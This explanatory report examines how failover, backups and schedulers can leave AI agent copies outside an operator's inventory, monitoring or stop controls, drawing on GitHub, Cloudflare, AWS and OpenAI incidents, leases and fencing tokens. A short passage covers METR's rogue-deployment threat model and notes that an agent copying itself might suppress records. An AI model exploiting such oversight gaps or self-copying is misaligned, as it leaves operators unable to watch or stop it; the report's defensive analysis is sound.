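# Disaster recovery and failover as a source of unsupervised AI instances

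## What fails over, and what counts as unsupervised

Disaster recovery is the work of bringing computer systems back after a fire, a power failure or another major disruption. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines a disaster recovery plan as a plan for restoring a system at an alternate site after an emergency. To make that possible, operators keep copies of files, spare servers and sometimes a complete second installation in another city. Moving work from a failed system to a standby is called failover, and moving it back is called failback.

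Companies run AI systems under the same arrangements. An instance is one running copy of an AI system, with its model, settings, memory and credentials. Recovery procedures create instances, often automatically and in a hurry. An instance is unsupervised when the operator's inventory, monitoring or stop controls do not reach it. Calling an instance unsupervised implies nothing about what the AI intends.

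### Two copies of one agent

Suppose a company issues customer refunds with an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human involvement. The agent runs in a cloud region in Ireland (a group of data centres that a provider operates as one location), and the company has prepared a standby in Frankfurt. A separate program, the control plane, assigns work and receives heartbeats, short signals that each agent sends at regular intervals.

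At 09:00 the network between Ireland and the control plane fails. The servers in Ireland still have power and can reach the payment system, so the agent there keeps working through its batch of 200 refunds. By 09:05 the agent has missed enough heartbeats that the control plane treats it as dead and gives the batch to a new instance in Frankfurt. When the network recovers at 09:40, two instances hold the same batch and the same authority to pay.

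The example is hypothetical, but both behaviors in it come from published advice. In *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination*, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises customers to design agents that finish work in progress during a brief loss of the control plane. It also advises them to reassign the tasks of agents that miss heartbeats. Each piece of advice is sensible alone, because an agent that failed at every network fault would be of little use in an outage, and a control plane that never reassigned work would leave the tasks of dead agents unfinished. AWS intends reassignment for agents that have actually stopped responding, but the control plane can't distinguish a dead agent from an unreachable one, because it receives no heartbeats from either. Following both pieces of advice can therefore produce two live instances, though this is an inference that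 AWS does not draw.

Microsoft's *What are failover and failback?* comes closer to describing the overlap. It says the previous primary may have kept working or writing data during a failover and even after it, and staff often have to resolve the resulting conflicts by hand. The old copy may also receive new work, because client programs can hold on to its network address for some time after the switch. Microsoft's four general steps for failover are to detect the failure, decide to fail over, select a new primary and redirect requests. None of these steps stops the old instance. Engineers do have techniques for that, mainly leases (permissions to run that expire unless renewed) and fencing (blocking the old copy from acting).

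### Backups, replicas and standbys

The kind of recovery arrangement determines how many copies exist and how many of them are running. Microsoft's *What are redundancy, replication, and backup?* distinguishes a backup, which is a timestamped copy from which an operator can restore lost data, from replication, which keeps several copies of live data in step. If someone deletes a record by mistake, replication deletes it from every replica, but last night's backup still contains it. Restoring from a backup can also bring back a retired AI agent, because deleting the agent's settings removes them from the replicas but not from existing backups.

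Some replication leaves deleted files behind too. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* explains that, by default, Amazon's file-storage service keeps the copy in the recovery region when someone deletes a file in the first region. This protects customers against malicious deletion, but it also makes a deletion in one region weak proof that the file is gone.

In an active-passive arrangement, one copy does the work and the others stand by. In an active-active arrangement, several copies serve users at once. If one fails, its traffic shifts to the others, which is not failover in the strict sense. Passive standbys vary in readiness. With what AWS calls a pilot light, the databases run but the application servers stay off until needed. A warm standby already runs at reduced size and can take requests immediately. A "standby" may therefore be a running AI instance or a set of files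 from which one could start, and an operator counting instances has to find out which.

The choice depends on two targets. Microsoft's glossary defines the recovery time objective (RTO) as the maximum acceptable time to restore operations after a disaster. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the maximum acceptable loss of data, measured in time. Suppose the refund company had no standby and backed up the agent's memory every four hours, at 04:00, 08:00 and 12:00, with an RTO of two hours and an RPO of four. The region fails at 11:30. At 13:00 the company has an instance running from the 08:00 backup.

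- Downtime: 13:00 − 11:30 = 1.5 hours, inside the two-hour RTO.
- Lost data: 11:30 − 08:00 = 3.5 hours, inside the four-hour RPO.

With an RPO of one hour, the company would have missed the target, and it would have needed more frequent backups rather than a faster restart to meet it. Even though the company met both of its actual targets, the restored agent has no record of anything after 08:00. If a supervisor told the agent at 10:15 to stop paying a suspected fraudster, and that instruction existed only in the agent's memory, it is lost. Neither target measures whether the restored instance is supervised.

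Shorter recovery targets cost more to meet. Microsoft estimates that Foundry, its platform for building and running AI agents, would be down for minutes and lose almost no data if both regions were active. If much of the second region still needed deploying, it would be down for about two to eight hours and lose hours of data. A business that cannot tolerate hours of downtime therefore has a reason to keep more of its AI system running in two regions.

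### The parts of a deployment

A deployed AI system has several parts, and they do not fail over together. Microsoft warns that Foundry has no built-in automatic failover, and that its Agent Service, which runs the agents, does not replicate state or create backups. Customers have to build recovery for each part themselves. The table follows Microsoft's guidance for moving to a second region.

| Part | What it is | In a Foundry recovery |
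|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of learned numbers that makes up the model | The customer sets up a second deployment of each model |
| Serving process | The software that runs the model and connects it to tools | Software images cross if the customer turns on copying between regions |
| Agent memory | Past conversations and uploaded files | The standby agent starts without it |
| Task queue | Work waiting or under way | Jobs in progress do not move; the customer submits them again |
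| Credentials | Keys and passwords that let the agent act | Both regions use one key vault, which fails over automatically |
| Safeguards | Filters, firewall rules and approval steps | The customer keeps the standby's network rules in step |
| Logs | The record of what the agent did | The customer creates a separate monitoring service in each region |

The last three rows matter most for supervision. The key vault fails over without any action by the customer, but the second region has logs only if someone set up monitoring there in advance. A customer who forgets can end up with a standby agent that has working keys and leaves no record of how it uses them. The task-queue row matters because a job can run twice if the customer resubmits it in the second region and the original resumes when the first region recovers. Both risks are inferences from how Microsoft divides the responsibilities,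 and Microsoft reports no case of either.

Amazon's services separate along similar lines. AWS's *Agents layer* lists memory, identity and the running of an agent's code as distinct services. A part can be lost in a restore even when the operator backed it up. AWS's backup tool saves a server's monitoring configuration, its access role and its tags, the labels that many companies use to record who owns what. But it applies those settings only when the customer restores the server to the same region, and a regional disaster calls for restoring to a different one. The missing access role offers some protection, because the new server has less power to act until someone grants it a role again. An engineer under pressure to restore service will probably notice the missing role before the missing monitoring, because the server cannot do its job without the role, while missing monitoring breaks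 nothing that a customer would see.

### Three tests of supervision

An instance is unsupervised if it is missing from the operator's inventory (the record of which instances are allowed to run, where, and under whose responsibility), if it sends nothing to the monitors, or if a stop command fails to reach it. These three conditions have different causes and need different repairs.

The most ordinary problem is an inaccurate inventory. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends a registry that holds each agent's identifier, owner, dependencies and stage of life. AWS warns against registries that nobody updates once an agent is live, and against leaving retired agents running with active permissions long after they have been replaced. Such an agent may still write logs and would stop if told to, but nobody tells it to because,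 according to the records, it no longer exists. Failover can quickly make a registry inaccurate too. In a Foundry recovery, the standby agents are new agents with new identifiers, so a registry that lists the old identifiers is wrong as soon as service resumes.

The gap looks worse from outside the company. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out that it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system, and propose identifiers for individual instances. Their "instance" is roughly one chat session, much smaller than a running copy of a whole system, but the same reasoning applies to such copies. Two copies of one agent can behave differently, and an investigator cannot tell from system-wide documentation which one acted.

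The server restored to a new region from an AWS backup could fail only the monitoring test. Suppose the engineer who restored it entered it in the registry and can shut it down from a console, but nobody can see what it is doing. Products already on the market differ widely in the monitoring they offer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. It found that 12 offered users either no usage monitoring or only a notice when they reached a limit. For many business products, it could not establish whether anyone can monitor an individual run. These figures describe what customers can find out, since developers may keep undisclosed internal logs.

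OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an incident that illustrates the stop test, though the software involved was not an AI and nothing had failed over. On December 11, 2024, engineers rolled out a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements, across hundreds of server clusters. It flooded the control planes of most of the large clusters with requests. Alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and by 3:16 the engineers had identified the service as the cause, but they could not switch it off because removing it required the control planes it had overwhelmed. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38.

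OpenAI promised emergency access to the control plane under any circumstances. It also promised to make the servers that answer users' requests survive longer without the control plane. That improves reliability, but without the emergency access it would also extend how long programs can run where a stop command can't reach them.

Stop controls can also be too broad. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four agents that run autonomously. On some business platforms, operators can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so stopping a stray copy would also mean shutting down the authorised one.

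The refund agent in Ireland fails different tests before and after 09:40. From 09:00 to 09:40 it is still listed in the company's inventory, but the company receives no heartbeats or logs from it and cannot send it commands. After 09:40 its logs arrive again and a stop command would work, but the inventory now lists Frankfurt as the instance in charge of the batch, and no entry authorises the copy in Ireland to run. A company that checked only for missing heartbeats would conclude at 09:41 that the problem was over.

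### Accidental and deliberate copies

From the outside, a stray copy left by a failover resembles a "rogue deployment", which AI safety researchers worry about for other reasons. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust.

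METR's definition, read literally, might include a forgotten standby. Its analysis does not, because METR examines whether agents would attempt harmful actions and whether the attempts could succeed. An operational fault can occur without any motive. A script starts the second copy because an engineer wrote it that way, and both copies then do the same assigned work. The two cases also call for different investigations. After a failover, the recovery software's records should show what started the copy and when. An agent that had copied itself on purpose might have reason to prevent such records from being created.

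People can also cause the fault manually. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions unfinished controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends. It also reports that Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. Some forms therefore remain outside that monitoring, and this need not involve any misbehaviour by a model.

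### The public evidence

As of December 2026, no known public report describes a failover that left an AI instance unsupervised at a frontier AI company. The reasons to take the possibility seriously come from how ordinary software behaves and from incidents that share one or two features with such a failover.

The silence is hard to interpret. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it let participants withdraw without announcement and redact non-public information about themselves. The fault also tends to go unreported because an operator has nothing to report about an instance that is missing from the inventory and sends no logs. Even when an incident is public, it can be unclear whether logs exist. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress sent Anthropic a follow-up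 letter about incidents in test environments, not about a failover. The office asked for a second time whether anyone collected network logs from those environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. According to the letter, Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question.

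## Two live copies after a network fault: GitHub in 2018

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, has published a detailed account of a failover that left two conflicting copies of its data. The failover involved databases and no AI. As in the refund example, the fault began when a network link broke while the machines on both sides kept working.

### Forty-three seconds

GitHub kept its user logins, discussions and proposed code changes in groups of MySQL database servers. In each group one server, the primary, accepted new data, and the others, called replicas, copied its changes. The primaries were in a data centre on the US East Coast. A program called Orchestrator monitored them and promoted a replica if a primary failed. Copies of Orchestrator ran at several sites, and only a copy backed by a majority of them could promote a replica.

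According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), routine work on failing optical equipment cut the East Coast data centre off from the company's network hub for 43 seconds, starting at 22:52 UTC. The Orchestrator copies on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast could still reach each other and formed a majority, so they began promoting West Coast servers. When the link came back, GitHub's applications immediately started sending new data to the West Coast.

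By then the East Coast servers held a few seconds of writes (additions and changes to the data) that had never reached the West Coast. One of the busiest groups had only 954 of them. Because each coast now had data that the other lacked, GitHub could not safely hand the primary role back. Alerts started at 22:54. Eight minutes later engineers checked Orchestrator's list of database servers and found only West Coast machines on it. While they worked out how to rebuild the East Coast primaries, the West Coast accumulated nearly 40 minutes of new writes.

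Discarding those 40 minutes of writes would have restored service sooner but lost users' work, so GitHub kept them and rebuilt the East Coast databases around them. Meanwhile, its East Coast applications had to send every write across the country, which made the site unusable for many people. Engineers spent hours restoring several terabytes of backups and had all the primary databases back on the East Coast at 11:12 the next morning. They then worked through a backlog of more than five million webhook events (automatic notifications to other companies' software) and 80,000 website builds. About 200,000 of the notifications had expired, and the system dropped them before anyone noticed. Service was back to normal after 24 hours and 11 minutes, roughly 2,000 times as long as the network break. GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, although its staff were still reconciling some writes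 by hand nine days after the outage.

Split-brain is a fault in which two copies each act as the only active one. GitHub's analysis does not use the term, and its timeline only partly supports the label. The applications switched to the West Coast once the link was back, so the timeline does not show that both coasts were accepting writes at the same time. The fault still left two histories, each missing entries that the other had, which is what makes split-brain damaging.

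In June 2018, four months before the outage, GitHub (2018) described its failover design in *MySQL High Availability at GitHub* and acknowledged that applications inside an isolated data centre could keep writing to the old primary. Majority voting determines who may appoint a new primary, but it does not stop the old one. Orchestrator would switch the old primary to read-only "if possible", but it could not do this when the server was unreachable. Engineers were therefore building a mechanism inside each data centre to shut down an isolated primary, a technique called STONITH ("shoot the other node in the head"). They expected the old and new primaries to overlap briefly even with this mechanism, and judged that "the operational cost of avoiding split-brains altogether is very high".

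GitHub also used semi-synchronous replication, in which a primary waits for a replica to confirm each write, but this could not have prevented split-brain. GitHub had turned it on for replicas in the same data centre as the primary, and those could keep confirming writes during a network break. If no confirmation came within half a second, the primary could carry on without one. Noach notes in *MySQL semi-sync replication* that, in general, the method makes writes durable but does not prevent split-brain.

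Orchestrator had acted as configured. One of the remedies GitHub announced was to change that configuration so that Orchestrator would no longer promote a primary in another region. The drawback is that a person would have to order the move even if the East Coast site were destroyed.

### Dead or unreachable

Orchestrator had the same problem as the control plane in the refund example. A silent machine may be dead, unreachable, or running so slowly that its messages are late. Kleppmann (2016) writes that timeouts are "just a guess that something is wrong". He cites an earlier incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. Any monitor with a shorter timeout would have declared healthy machines dead.

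Google's engineers met the same limit at a much larger scale. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that assigns Google's programs to machines. Borg cannot distinguish the failure of many machines from a network partition, in which two groups of machines keep running but cannot communicate with each other. It therefore limits how quickly it reassigns work from machines that have stopped responding.

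An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting longer before failing over. GitHub's databases usually completed a failover in 10 to 13 seconds, so a 43-second break left enough time for one. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, by default waits 40 seconds before it treats a machine as unhealthy and another five minutes before it replaces the programs there, according to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*. A 43-second break would have ended before any programs were replaced. But waiting also delays recovery when a machine really has failed, and a wait of that length wouldn't prevent a false alarm during a 40-minute break.

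The operator also cannot rely on the old copy to give up its role on command. In an earlier GitHub design, the old primary had to release its network address before the new one took it over, but a server that had just failed often could not respond. GitHub's 2018 design dropped that step, which made failover faster and more reliable but allowed it to finish without anyone confirming that the old primary had stopped.

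### How schedulers treat the old copy

Schedulers such as Borg, Kubernetes and HashiCorp's Nomad are programs that decide which machine runs each piece of software and restart it elsewhere after a failure. The table compares what they do when a machine stops responding. Its sources are the Borg paper, AWS's tests, Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* and HashiCorp's *disconnect block in the job specification*.

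| Scheduler and setting | When the replacement starts | The old copy during the break | When contact returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg | After several missed polls, a few seconds apart | Keeps running | Borg kills the old copy |
| Kubernetes, Deployment | After 5 minutes 40 seconds | Keeps running, with the status "Terminating" | Kubernetes removes the old copy |
| Kubernetes, StatefulSet | Only once the old copy's record is gone | Keeps running | Kubernetes kills the old copy, then replaces it |
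| Nomad, default | After missed heartbeats and 10 seconds' grace | Keeps running | The old run ends, because Nomad has marked it lost |
| Nomad, `stop_on_client_after` of 90 seconds | 90 seconds after the grace period | Stops itself after 90 seconds | Nothing is left to stop |
| Nomad, `lost_after` | At once, unless the operator turns replacement off | Keeps running | Nomad keeps one copy, by a rule the operator chose |

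In five of the six rows, the old copy keeps running. Google deliberately designed Borg this way so that programs would survive the loss of the controller that manages them. A machine that loses contact with the controller carries on as normal. Borg does clean up duplicates, but the kill order needs a working network, so the duplicates last until the connection is restored.

Kubernetes makes it harder to keep an inventory of what is running. It runs software in units called pods, and interchangeable copies are usually managed as a Deployment. When a machine loses contact, the administrator's list shows the Deployment's old pods as "Terminating", but the machine has not received the instruction to stop them. AWS found that they keep running until the machine reconnects. If at least 55% of the machines in one zone are unreachable, Kubernetes usually cancels the replacement pods, presumably because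 so wide a loss looks more like a network fault than like dead machines. But if an entire zone drops out while other zones stay healthy, the replacements go ahead. A machine that restarts while out of contact does not start its old pods again, because it cannot fetch the list of what to run.

StatefulSets are for software in which each copy has its own identity, such as the members of a database group. Kubernetes tries to guarantee that at most one pod runs per identity, so it does not replace a pod it cannot reach. If the pod's machine never comes back, the replacement may never start. *KEP-2268*, a Kubernetes design proposal, describes pods stuck in that state "forever" and an application that cannot work properly without them. It proposes deleting such pods by force.

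An administrator can already force a pod's deletion by hand, a step the documentation warns about. A forced deletion frees the pod's name at once, without waiting for confirmation that the pod has stopped. Kubernetes may then start a second pod under the same identity while the first is still running. By giving the command, the administrator vouches that the old pod will never again contact the others. SysEleven, a cloud provider, tells its customers that the command removes the pods from Kubernetes' storage while their containers keep running on the broken machine. It adds that this will most likely not matter, since the machine is about to go away. If the machine survives, though, the program keeps running after an administrator has deleted its entry in the inventory. An AI agent left in that state would fail the inventory test from the moment the administrator gave the command.

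Duplicates can appear without any network fault. In Kubernetes, a Job runs a task to completion. By default, it starts a replacement as soon as a pod begins shutting down, so two pods can hold the same position for a while (Kubernetes, 2025). TensorFlow and JAX, two common machine-learning frameworks, expect exactly one pod in each position, so the overlap breaks programs written with them. An option to wait for the old pod to finish became generally available in version 1.34.

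Nomad leaves the choice to the operator. With `lost_after`, both copies may run during the break. On reconnection, Nomad can keep the original, the replacement, the copy that has run longest or the one on the better-suited machine. HashiCorp's *Choosing the Right disconnect Reconcile Mode in Nomad* recommends keeping the replacement in most cases, as the safest way to minimise downtime. It also advises caution with the rule that favours the original, which behaved inconsistently in some tests. Under every rule, Nomad keeps one copy and stops the other without combining their work.

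With `stop_on_client_after`, the cut-off machine stops the program without outside instruction. That safeguard has failed too. tgross (2025), a member of the Nomad project, reported that the code could lock up when several programs on one machine had to stop at the same moment, which happens when a machine loses contact while running several programs with the same time limit.

### Leases

Nomad's self-stopping setting is a simple form of lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, who proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of shared files, define a lease as a contract giving its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. The same idea has since spread to much else, and some proposals for keeping count of AI systems would apply it to the chips. For an agent with a 60-second lease it would work like this:

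1. The agent asks a lease service for permission to work. The service grants 60 seconds and notes the time.
2. The agent renews every 20 seconds, and each renewal starts a fresh 60 seconds.
3. If renewals stop getting through, the agent stops work before its own countdown reaches zero.
4. The service waits until the lease must have run out, and only then gives permission to a replacement.

Once the service stops receiving messages from the old copy, it only has to wait, which it can do during any network break. It never has to reach the old copy, but its clock must agree well enough with the agent's. Gray and Cheriton point out that only two clock errors are dangerous. If the holder's clock runs slow, the holder keeps using an expired lease. If the service's clock runs fast, the service gives the lease to another holder too early. The opposite errors only waste some time.

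Suppose either clock may be wrong by up to 1%. In the worst case the agent's clock is 1% slow, and it counts off its 60 seconds while 60 ÷ 0.99 = 60.6 real seconds go by. The service's clock is 1% fast, so it shows 60.6 × 1.01 = 61.2 seconds over the same stretch. The service must therefore wait until its own clock shows

60 × 1.01 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 61.2 seconds

since the last renewal before it lets a replacement start. The safety margin is 1.2 seconds. It grows in proportion to the lease, so a one-hour lease needs 3,600 × 1.01 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 3,673 seconds, a margin of about 73 seconds.

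The sum depends on two conditions. First, clock drift must have a known limit, since no margin covers a clock that may be wrong by any amount. Second, the agent must start its countdown when it sends the renewal request. If it started when the reply arrived, the reply's travel time would lengthen the lease on the agent's side only. To correct for this, Gray and Cheriton subtract the message time and an allowance for clock error from the period the holder may use.

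They favoured short leases. In their measurements of a file system, a 10-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of the level with a check at every use, and longer leases saved little more. For AI agents, a failure of the lease service itself is a harder problem. Suppose the service is down for ten minutes while the agents and their network are healthy, and the agents renew after a third of each term. The figures for the agents assume accurate clocks, and the replacement wait allows for the 1% error.

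| | 60-second lease | One-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| Permission left when the lease service fails | 40 to 60 seconds | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Work each healthy agent loses | At least 9 minutes | None |
| Longest an unreachable agent can go on working | 60 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Wait before a replacement may start, from the last renewal | 61.2 seconds | 61 minutes 13 seconds |

With the short lease, a fault in one supporting service stops every agent within a minute. HashiCorp warns its customers that self-stopping programs also halt if Nomad's own servers fail. With the long lease, nobody notices a ten-minute fault, but an operator who wants to withdraw an agent's permission by refusing to renew it may have to wait an hour. A customer whose agent has really died may have to wait just as long.

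Nine minutes is a minimum, because the leases do not all return as soon as the service does. In Amazon's outage of October 2025, a fault in one database service spread to the software that holds leases on the company's servers. According to Bellew (2025), *AWS DynamoDB US-East-1 Outage Explained*, the original fault was repaired at 2:25 a.m. and the leases were restored at 5:28 a.m. The lease-handling software was overloaded for most of the three hours in between.

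### Fencing tokens

A lease works only if its holder detects that it has expired, and Kleppmann shows how a well-written program can fail to do so. A program obtains a lease, checks that it is still valid and prepares to write to a shared file. It then freezes, perhaps because its language runtime has paused it to free up memory, and such pauses have been known to last minutes. The lease expires and a second program takes over. When the first program resumes, it has already passed the check, so it writes to the file. Checking again just before the write would not help, because the program can freeze between that check and the write. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug. A slow network has the same effect if the program sends its write before the lease expires but the write arrives afterwards.

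The remedy is a fencing token, a number that the lease service raises by one each time it grants the lease. Kleppmann uses 33 and 34:

1. The first program receives the lease with token 33, then freezes until the lease has expired.
2. The second program receives the lease with token 34 and sends its write with that number attached.
3. The storage service carries out the write and remembers 34 as the highest number it has seen.
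4. The first program resumes and sends its write with token 33. The storage service sees that the number has gone backwards and refuses.

Comparing the numbers doesn't require a clock, so it works however long the freeze lasts. But the storage service will accept requests numbered 33 until it receives one numbered 34, so a replacement should send a request as soon as it starts. Fencing also leaves the old program running, and blocks its requests only at services that check the numbers.

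Amazon's October 2025 outage began with an out-of-date check. Several worker programs were updating the records that translate the names of Amazon's services into network addresses. According to AWS's summary, each worker checked only once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One worker was slow, and another applied a newer plan before it finished. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* describes the slow worker's check as stale by the time it replaced that plan with its older one. A clean-up step then deleted the old plan while it was in use, which left the database service DynamoDB with no address. The address system would have rejected the old plan if it had compared plan numbers at every write.

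Some AI agents already run on systems with partial fencing. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers small stateful programs called Durable Objects and aims to run only one instance of each at a time worldwide. According to its *Known issues*, Cloudflare enforces this when an object starts handling a new event and whenever it uses its storage. If a newer instance starts elsewhere between those checks, the older one gets an error the next time it uses its storage. Cloudflare acknowledges that if the older one finishes without using its storage, it may get no sign that it has been replaced. According to the engineering reference site sysdesign-wiki, Cloudflare's Project Think builds AI agents on Durable Objects and gives each agent its own database. An agent that is using outside services, and not its own database, could therefore keep working for a time after its replacement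 had started. Cloudflare has not reported such a case among its agents.

### Two agents with the same keys

The refund agent illustrates what these mechanisms could imply for AI agents, though this is inference. Suppose the agent in Ireland begins its batch at 09:00, just as the link fails, and pays four refunds a minute. The copy in Frankfurt starts at the top of the same list at 09:05 and works at the same rate. When the network recovers at 09:40, the agent in Ireland has paid 160 customers and the copy in Frankfurt has paid 140. If the payment service doesn't reject repeated payments, those 140 customers have been refunded twice.

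If the agent has a 60-second lease, renewed just before the break, Ireland stops at 09:01 after four payments. Frankfurt starts at 09:05 and repeats them. The lease keeps the two copies from working at the same time and cuts the double payments from 140 to four, but it does not give Frankfurt a record of what Ireland did in its last minute. With a one-hour lease, Frankfurt may not start before 10:01. Ireland carries on alone, reconnects at 09:40 and finishes the batch at 09:50 with no double payments. This is the best of the three outcomes for the customers, but supervision is no better than with no lease, because an agent with the power to pay worked for 40 minutes while the company could neither watch nor stop it.

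The agents' memories are harder to repair than the payments because they also hold conclusions. GitHub could extract the stray writes from its database logs and separate those it could reconcile automatically from those it would have to raise with users. Some needed no repair because users had since made the same changes again. But the Ireland agent might have read a complaint at 09:20 and decided that one shop's receipts were forged, while the Frankfurt agent, which never saw the complaint, went on accepting them. If the company follows HashiCorp's advice and keeps the replacement, it loses the warning about the shop, and perhaps the only account of why the Ireland agent refused certain claims. If it merges both memories into one agent, that agent has contradictory notes about whether the receipts are forged. GitHub paused the jobs that were still writing data before attempting any repair.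 The equivalent here would be to stop both agents and save both memories before deleting either.

Shared credentials slow the clean-up. If both copies use the same key, the payment service's log shows one customer making all the payments, and cancelling the key stops the authorised agent along with the stray one. Separate keys that expire after a minute or so would solve both problems. The payment service, rather than the agent, would then check for expiry, so a frozen or slow agent could not make payments after its time ran out. Otherwise, an agent may check its lease, wait a long while for the model's next response, and then act after the lease has expired, which does the same harm as the freeze in Kleppmann's example.

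A payment service can reject an old key or token, but most other systems an agent uses have no such check. If the stray copy in Ireland emails a customer that a refund is on its way, the customer's mail server cannot detect that the copy in Frankfurt took over the case ten minutes earlier.

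## Services that ran while their logs were down: Cloudflare and later outages

An operator can lose the ability to monitor a program even when only one copy is running, because logs and measurements pass through separate servers that can fail while the program keeps running. Cloudflare had a long failure of this kind in November 2023, though it involved no AI.

### Cloudflare's power failure

Cloudflare relays and protects traffic for its customers' websites through servers in cities around the world, which it calls its edge. Customers change their settings through a control plane. In 2023 the control plane and the systems that process logs ran mainly in three data centres around Hillsboro, Oregon. Cloudflare's chief executive explains in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023) that most critical control-plane services ran on a cluster spread across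 all three buildings, so that they could continue if one building failed. Cloudflare deliberately left logging out of this arrangement. If the logging systems went down, edge servers would queue the logs and send them later, and Cloudflare considered late analytics acceptable.

At 08:50 UTC on November 2, unplanned maintenance by the local electricity company cut one of the power feeds to the largest building. Flexential, which runs the building, started its generators without telling Cloudflare, whose monitoring tools could not detect the change. At about 11:40 an electrical fault cut off the remaining supply, and the protective equipment shut down all ten generators. The backup batteries should have lasted about ten minutes, but Cloudflare's equipment began to fail after four. Cloudflare first learned of the problem at 11:44, when the building's routers dropped off the network.

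The other two buildings took over most of the shared cluster's work as planned. Some services failed anyway because they depended on Kafka and ClickHouse, two programs that handled logs and analytics and ran only in the largest building, which had lost power. Cloudflare had rehearsed losing each of the other two buildings, and losing the cluster's machines in the largest one. But it had never switched off that whole building, so it had missed how much depended on the logging systems there.

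Faulty circuit breakers then delayed the repair. At 13:40 Cloudflare decided to move the services that were down to its disaster recovery sites in Europe, and the first were running three minutes later. Requests that had been failing since the morning overwhelmed the restored services, so engineers had to limit how many were accepted. By 17:57 the services that had moved successfully were stable. The recovery sites could not run some of the log-processing services, which stayed down until the Oregon building was working again.

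Clean power returned there at 22:48, but Prince sent most of the tired staff to rest and started the rebuild the next morning. The power had probably gone on and off several times, so nobody knew what state the servers were in, and Cloudflare rebuilt them all from scratch. The servers that manage configuration took three hours, and each of the thousands of others took between ten minutes and two hours. This was slow, but a similar rebuild would help an operator of AI agents, because a rebuilt server starts only what the current configuration lists, while a restarted one may resume whatever it was doing before the fault.

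### Services first, logs later

The table follows Prince's account of what came back and when.

| Part of Cloudflare | During the outage | Working again (UTC) | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer traffic | Kept flowing | Never stopped | None reported |
| Settings and most other control-plane services | Unavailable or unreliable at times | Mostly by 17:57 on November 2 | None reported |
| Analytics | Disrupted | By 04:25 on November 4 | Gaps in some datasets with no European copy |
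| Log push, which delivers raw logs to customers | Stopped for most of the outage | By 04:25 on November 4 | Logs that did not arrive at the time |

Most of the control plane was back after 6 hours and 13 minutes, but full recovery took 40 hours and 41 minutes. For the 34 hours in between, most customers could run their websites and change their settings but could not get their raw logs. Earlier on the first day, they had also been unable at times to change their settings. An AI agent running at such a time would keep working while its operator could not read its logs or, if the stop command went through the same control plane, shut it down.

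Cloudflare had expected logs to arrive late, but many never reached log-push customers. Prince does not explain why the queues at the edge failed to preserve them. He promised a recovery plan under which Cloudflare would drop no logs even if all its core data centres failed.

The same building lost power again less than five months later, on March 26, 2024. According to Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)*, the logging and analytics systems still ran primarily in the Portland-area data centres.

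### The failsafe that flooded a buffer

Cloudflare lost more logs that November, this time without a power failure or a failover. On November 14, 2024, about 55% of the logs it would normally have sent to customers over roughly 3.5 hours never reached them, according to Cloudflare (2024). It usually sends about 4.5 trillion log entries a day. At an even rate, the loss would come to

4.5 trillion ÷ 24 × 3.5 × 0.55 ≈ 360 billion entries.

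The fault passed through several programs in turn:

1. Engineers made a change to support a new type of log. A bug then produced a blank configuration for the program that forwards logs, as if no customer had asked for any.
2. The forwarding program had an old failsafe for a missing configuration, which was to forward the logs of every customer. The engineers corrected the blank configuration in under five minutes, but by then the failsafe had acted.
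3. The next program, Buftee, holds logs in a separate buffer for each delivery job, so that a slow delivery to one customer does not delay the others. It began creating buffers for everyone, and the total rose about fortyfold, to 40 million.
4. Buftee had protections against such a surge, but Cloudflare had never configured them. It became so overloaded that engineers could not operate it normally and had to reset and restart it completely.

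Cloudflare had designed the failsafe to send too many logs rather than too few. That was reasonable when it had fewer customers, but it had not regularly tested whether the programs further down the pipeline could handle the extra logs. It responded with alerts for these particular mistakes and a plan for regular overload tests, alongside its existing tests for the loss of a data centre. An operator who relies on a buffer to save an AI agent's logs would need similar tests, because a buffer that works on an ordinary day may fail under the surge an outage produces.

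### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, lost access to their mailboxes. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, cited by Redmond (2026) in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*. Connections to Exchange Online pass through a group of gateway servers, on which Microsoft had installed a fix in July. The fix contained a latent defect that, under heavy load, caused a server to use up its processor and memory and stop responding. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem is milder, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

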